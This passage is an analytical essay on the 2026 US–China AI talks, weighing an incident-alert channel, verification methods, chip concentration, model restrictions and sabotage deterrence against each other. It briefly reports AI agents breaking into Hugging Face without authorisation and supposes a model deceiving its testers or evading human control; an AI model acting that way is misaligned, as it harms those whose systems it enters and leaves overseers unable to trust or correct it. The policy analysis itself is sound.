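The formula also implies that the most useful concession depends on how many chips a state has. For a state with a million chips, halving the stock adds only 12 days, while cutting detection time from three months to one adds 60. For a state with 10,000, halving the stock adds more than three years. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) recommended a similar trade with Iran, whose negotiators seemed to have little room to compromise on centrifuge numbers but perhaps more on transparency. If the United States and China won't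 reduce their stocks to tens of thousands of chips, they would gain more from faster detection and response than from arguing over whether to cap them at 2 million or 4 million.

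## Conflicts between the aims in the US–China talks of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which could help them respond faster to an emergency. They also started a regular dialogue on AI risks. Neither arrangement lets one side inspect the other's chips, models or laboratories. A larger agreement would have to deal with misuse, loss of control and the race at once, and a measure that reduces one of these dangers can make another worse.

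### What the two governments agreed

The talks stem from a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but that the United States at first issued no matching statement. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the notification channel in Washington a few days later.

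The two governments described the result in similar terms. China's foreign ministry announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese ministry saying it respects the American wording. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

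When the channel was announced, the White House gave no start date for it and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

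Bessent said in November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, was more ambitious. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* called for a common scale for grading risks, a larger role for other countries, and rules on which incidents governments must report and how quickly, with consequences for those that fail to report.

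UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, so the results known by 24 November come from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control.

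Neither account explains how to check this. Harack and colleagues expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The promise is also easy to satisfy formally, because an officer who approves a target every few seconds is still a human taking part.

### What counts as an incident

Two experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both ideas literally to real and invented events.

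| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No | Unclear |
| An agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's systems and shuts them down | Yes | Yes |
| A spy copies the weights of an unreleased model | No | Not immediately |
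| A model deceives its testers inside a closed laboratory | No | No |

Neither definition covers the last two events, which would matter a great deal for preventing loss of control because they give warning before anything has gone badly wrong. A broader definition would cover them, but it would also require each government to tell its rival about the newest models and their weaknesses. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes deliberate attacks that use AI among the possible incidents. A government might report an attack by a criminal, but it is unlikely to report one that it carried out itself.

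The governments also can't report safety problems they don't know about. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and neither does the White House accord that six companies signed in September, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. China's government has far more power over its companies, but Delo describes responsibility as split among several agencies, some without enough technical staff. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

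Even with a law, defining which incidents must be reported may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years later, there is still no settled definition of an incident that a company must report.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why attacks need to be traced quickly. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about an attack from American computers for days before Washington had an explanation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack.

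### A declaration and a paper with wider aims

Other governments asked for more. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. It asks companies for mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)).

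Twenty-two leaders endorsed the Call, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The Call isn't binding and names no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also contains no request to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Its demands mostly concern misuse and loss of control, and would do little about a race.

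Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he wants to leave this open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved (enikos.gr's *AI*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, in *Statement*). The signatories could supply some of these themselves by requiring tests for any model sold in their countries, much as the EU does, but they can't give the United States and China a reason to trust each other's declarations.

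That is the subject of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars. They examine how negotiators could turn a broad goal into "concrete, checkable claims", and propose three approaches that complement one another:

- *Oversight-based* verification presumably relies on people and institutions, such as inspectors, auditors and regulators.
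- *Proof-based* verification would use mathematical evidence that a computer ran a particular calculation.
- *Infrastructure-based* verification would rely on the chips, network devices and buildings where the work takes place.

A specific claim such as "This company ran its monitor on every internal agent in October" can be checked, but a general one such as "AI must remain under human control" cannot. To check the October claim, an auditor could interview the staff, a proof could show that the monitor processed the stored records, and a network device could show whether those records were complete. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

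Scholars from both countries agreed on this much, which is encouraging, but they weren't negotiating for their governments and didn't have to choose between conflicting aims.

### Gathering chips in a few inspected sites

Agreements to prevent secret training work best if nearly all the chips are in a few known places. War on the Rocks describes data centres and their power supplies as visible infrastructure, and suggests that an agreement could require records of how owners used them. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would fit into about 20 to 30 one-gigawatt sites. Inspectors could watch that many sites continuously, and any large group of chips elsewhere would be suspicious.

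An enemy could use the same list of sites to choose targets. If a state gathered computing power that is now spread over hundreds of buildings, it could lose most of it in one night. Gathering chips also shortens breakout time, because a host that expelled the inspectors would already have its chips in one place.

The verifier and everyone who fears a secret project benefit. The owner gives up some military security, and a weaker state gives up more than a stronger one because it is less able to defend its sites. Small companies and universities would also have to keep their chips in government-controlled buildings and use them remotely.

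Designers have proposed slow links between small groups of chips, which would lengthen breakout time. Exposure to attack can also be useful, because under the AI Futures Project's plan for data centres in third countries, each state would hold the other's chips hostage.

A promise not to attack the sites would have the opposite effect. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January, through several crises, under an agreement not to attack them. A similar agreement could cover AI data centres, but negotiators would have to decide whether the promise still held for a state that broke the agreement. If it did, the violator could train its model at a protected site, but if it didn't, every accusation of cheating would put the sites at risk.

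### Restricting models to trusted users

Limiting a dangerous model to vetted users is one of the better protections against misuse. But to a rival government, this means American companies and agencies have a powerful tool for hacking and defence that Chinese ones lack.

Beijing already suspects such motives. Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Xi said in July that AI must always be under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

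American statements give some grounds for this suspicion. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States prepare for verification and diplomacy while extending its lead over China. It argues that a longer lead buys time to manage risks and gives the United States more leverage in negotiations. That makes sense from Washington's position, but a Chinese official could read these recommendations as a plan to extend the lead first and negotiate afterwards.

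Each country can suspect the other's motives for withholding models. Under its policy, DeepSeek would withhold the weights of models at the global frontier, and China's proposed export rules could have the same effect on other developers' models. If a Chinese model became the best at hacking and was kept inside China, Washington would probably suspect that safety was not the only reason.

Restrictions benefit possible victims of an attack and the companies on the trusted list. Defenders in countries without a leading developer lose the most, since criminals may get a comparable open model within months and the defenders may have no better one.

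One option is to share a restricted model's findings instead of the model itself. A developer could use the model to search for flaws in software that both countries rely on, and send the fixes to everyone at the same time. This helps defenders abroad, but a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated.

Governments could also agree on the conditions for release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries used the same tests and published the same kind of results, a restriction would look less like an excuse. Only five of China's ten leading developers have reported safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times. But common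 tests wouldn't settle who belongs on the trusted list, because China would want its own hospitals and power companies on it, and the United States would fear that Chinese intelligence would use their accounts.

### Keeping weights secret and open to inspection

Securing a model's weights protects the developer from theft and everyone else from what a thief might do with them, but it also makes the model harder to inspect. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on a large scale by using the models' answers. China called the accusation groundless. American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors amid such accusations, and Chinese companies also have secrets to protect.

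The strictest secrecy benefits both honest developers and cheats, because a rival can't tell them apart. It hurts inspectors, and might also hurt an honest state that wants to prove its compliance but can't do so safely.

Many specialists hope that cryptography can resolve this. Lawfare describes the basic idea, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other can confirm the result without seeing the data. For an AI model, it could work like this:

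1. The developer publishes a code computed from its weights. It can't later exchange the weights without changing the code.
2. Both sides agree on a test program.
3. The developer runs the test on the locked weights and produces the result together with a mathematical proof.
4. The verifier checks that the proof matches the code, the program and the result.

The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that modern cryptography can let outsiders verify that something happened without learning anything about a model's weights or data. Dong also suggests keeping records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, in a form that nobody can secretly alter.

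A proof of this kind can show that the weights behind the code passed the agreed test, but not that the test was any good, that the developer uses those weights in its laboratory, or that it has no other model. Producing such a proof also generally takes much more computation than the calculation itself, so a full proof for every answer of a large model isn't practical yet. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose avoids much of this extra computation, but requires hardware that both sides trust.

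The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each measured an explosion at the other's test site to try out the measuring equipment. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite it as cooperation between rivals that helped later arms control agreements. An equivalent for AI could use an old model with no commercial value, so that neither side would risk revealing valuable secrets. Both sides would try to cheat the verification system being tested and fix any weaknesses they found.

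### Sharing technology to win participation

States that have few chips and no leading developer gain little from a treaty that limits both. To get them to join, the leading states could offer a share of the benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

China already courts developing countries this way. Xi has offered to help them strengthen their AI abilities, warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform for the BRICS group of states (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The signatories of the Call make the more modest request that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

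A state that receives chips or models can use them for medicine, schools or industry. It can also use them for surveillance or attacks, or fail to protect them from people who would. A gift of 1,300 H100s is tiny by the standards of a race, but those chips could run about 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The recipients and exporting companies gain, while possible victims anywhere bear the added risk. Sharing with a close rival also raises the risk of a race, because China could use imported chips to catch up.

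Hosted access avoids part of the problem, because the provider keeps the weights and the chips. But the recipient would depend on a foreign company that reads its requests and can cut off its access, so limiting misuse this way would renew the complaint about hoarding.

US policy towards China is moving away from that answer. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Rentals are easier to monitor and stop than sales, so they would suit an agreement against misuse. But they still give a rival computing power, so a government in a race would want to restrict them.

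Knowledge about safety is the easiest thing to share. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in July that the two countries exchange ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. A detailed test of pathogen design may contain dangerous instructions, so they would have to keep the most sensitive questions private, but they would lose little by exchanging only the methods. However, a testing manual is probably not enough of an incentive for a country that wants better AI for its hospitals.

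### Stabilising a race with threats of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of consent. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and so would hold back.

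The sabotage could escalate from spies quietly interfering with a training run to cyberattacks on the data centre, and finally to bombing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states with these abilities are already close to such a standoff. They propose making it more stable by setting out the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities, and making projects more transparent to rivals.

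The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on a treaty, an agreed ratio of chips or trust. A state that fears losing the race has a strong interest in stopping a rival's project, so the threat is fairly believable. The argument also applies to loss of control, since other states have reason to stop a reckless developer whether the harm would come from its success or its failure.

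But each side would have to observe a lot:

- that the rival is approaching a dangerous ability and isn't just improving its products
- which data centres and teams the project depends on
- whether the sabotage worked, and how long the delay will last
- whether a failure in its own data centre was an attack or an accident

Progress towards a dangerous ability is the hardest of these to detect, because models improve in many small steps, whereas a missile launch is a clear event. METR also found that larger training runs didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a government watching data centres from space could miss such progress. It might then strike too late, or strike a harmless project for fear of acting too late.

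There is also little time to respond, since a state with a million H100s could finish a very large run in under two weeks. Destroying the site wouldn't erase the progress, because developers save copies of the weights during training. A developer that stored a copy elsewhere every hour could lose only an hour of work. It would then need other chips to continue, which a large state would have.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while a state that sabotages an AI project acts first. Its rival may have nuclear weapons and may say it was training a medical model. If the sabotage was a mistake, it could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

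Threats of sabotage also make verification harder, because they give states a reason to scatter, harden and hide their data centres, while inspectors want a few sites that are open to them. They would damage the incident channel too. The channel is useful only if a government believes its rival when it says an intrusion was an accident, and a government with a policy of secret sabotage has good reason to call its attacks accidents.

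Defenders of sabotage can reply that deterrence doesn't have to be reliable to calm a race, as Gan's example suggested, but unreliable deterrence doesn't help against loss of control. Sabotage seems more defensible as a last resort to back up an agreement with clear limits, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, than as a replacement for one. Under such an agreement, states would know in advance what would provoke an attack, although they could still be wrong about whether another state had crossed a limit.

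### Whether incident reporting is enough

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump told the other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

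Despite these limits, there is still a good case for the channel, because a warning that prevented one mistaken retaliation would justify years of meetings. The Korea Times article argues against any package deal. It recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest and letting each side see enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness.

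Others think the talks should aim much higher. The Center for American Progress argues that research on controlling AI mainly needs more time, and that the two countries should use their talks to provide it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't depend on trust. For these critics, a channel for reporting accidents doesn't address their causes, because both sides can use it perfectly and still build up chips, train larger models and hand more of their research to AI.

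The reporting channel checks none of the four subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out, and a state that never reports anything looks the same as one that has nothing to report. The channel could reduce the risk of a war caused by a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit a race. It would help prevent loss of control only if the governments reported warning signs as well as damage. It would do little to prevent misuse by a small group, because both governments might be unaware of it.

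The history of nuclear testing partly supports both views. In 1963, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban. Instead, they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. War on the Rocks points out that underground tests were the kind that required intrusive inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued through underground testing. The joint experiment on measuring those tests took place 25 years later.

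Negotiators on AI probably don't have 25 years. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue now to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Neither step commits either government to a limit, so both might fit within what McGuire thinks is politically possible. Building and testing verification equipment will take years, and the two governments could start before they agree on what counts as an incident.
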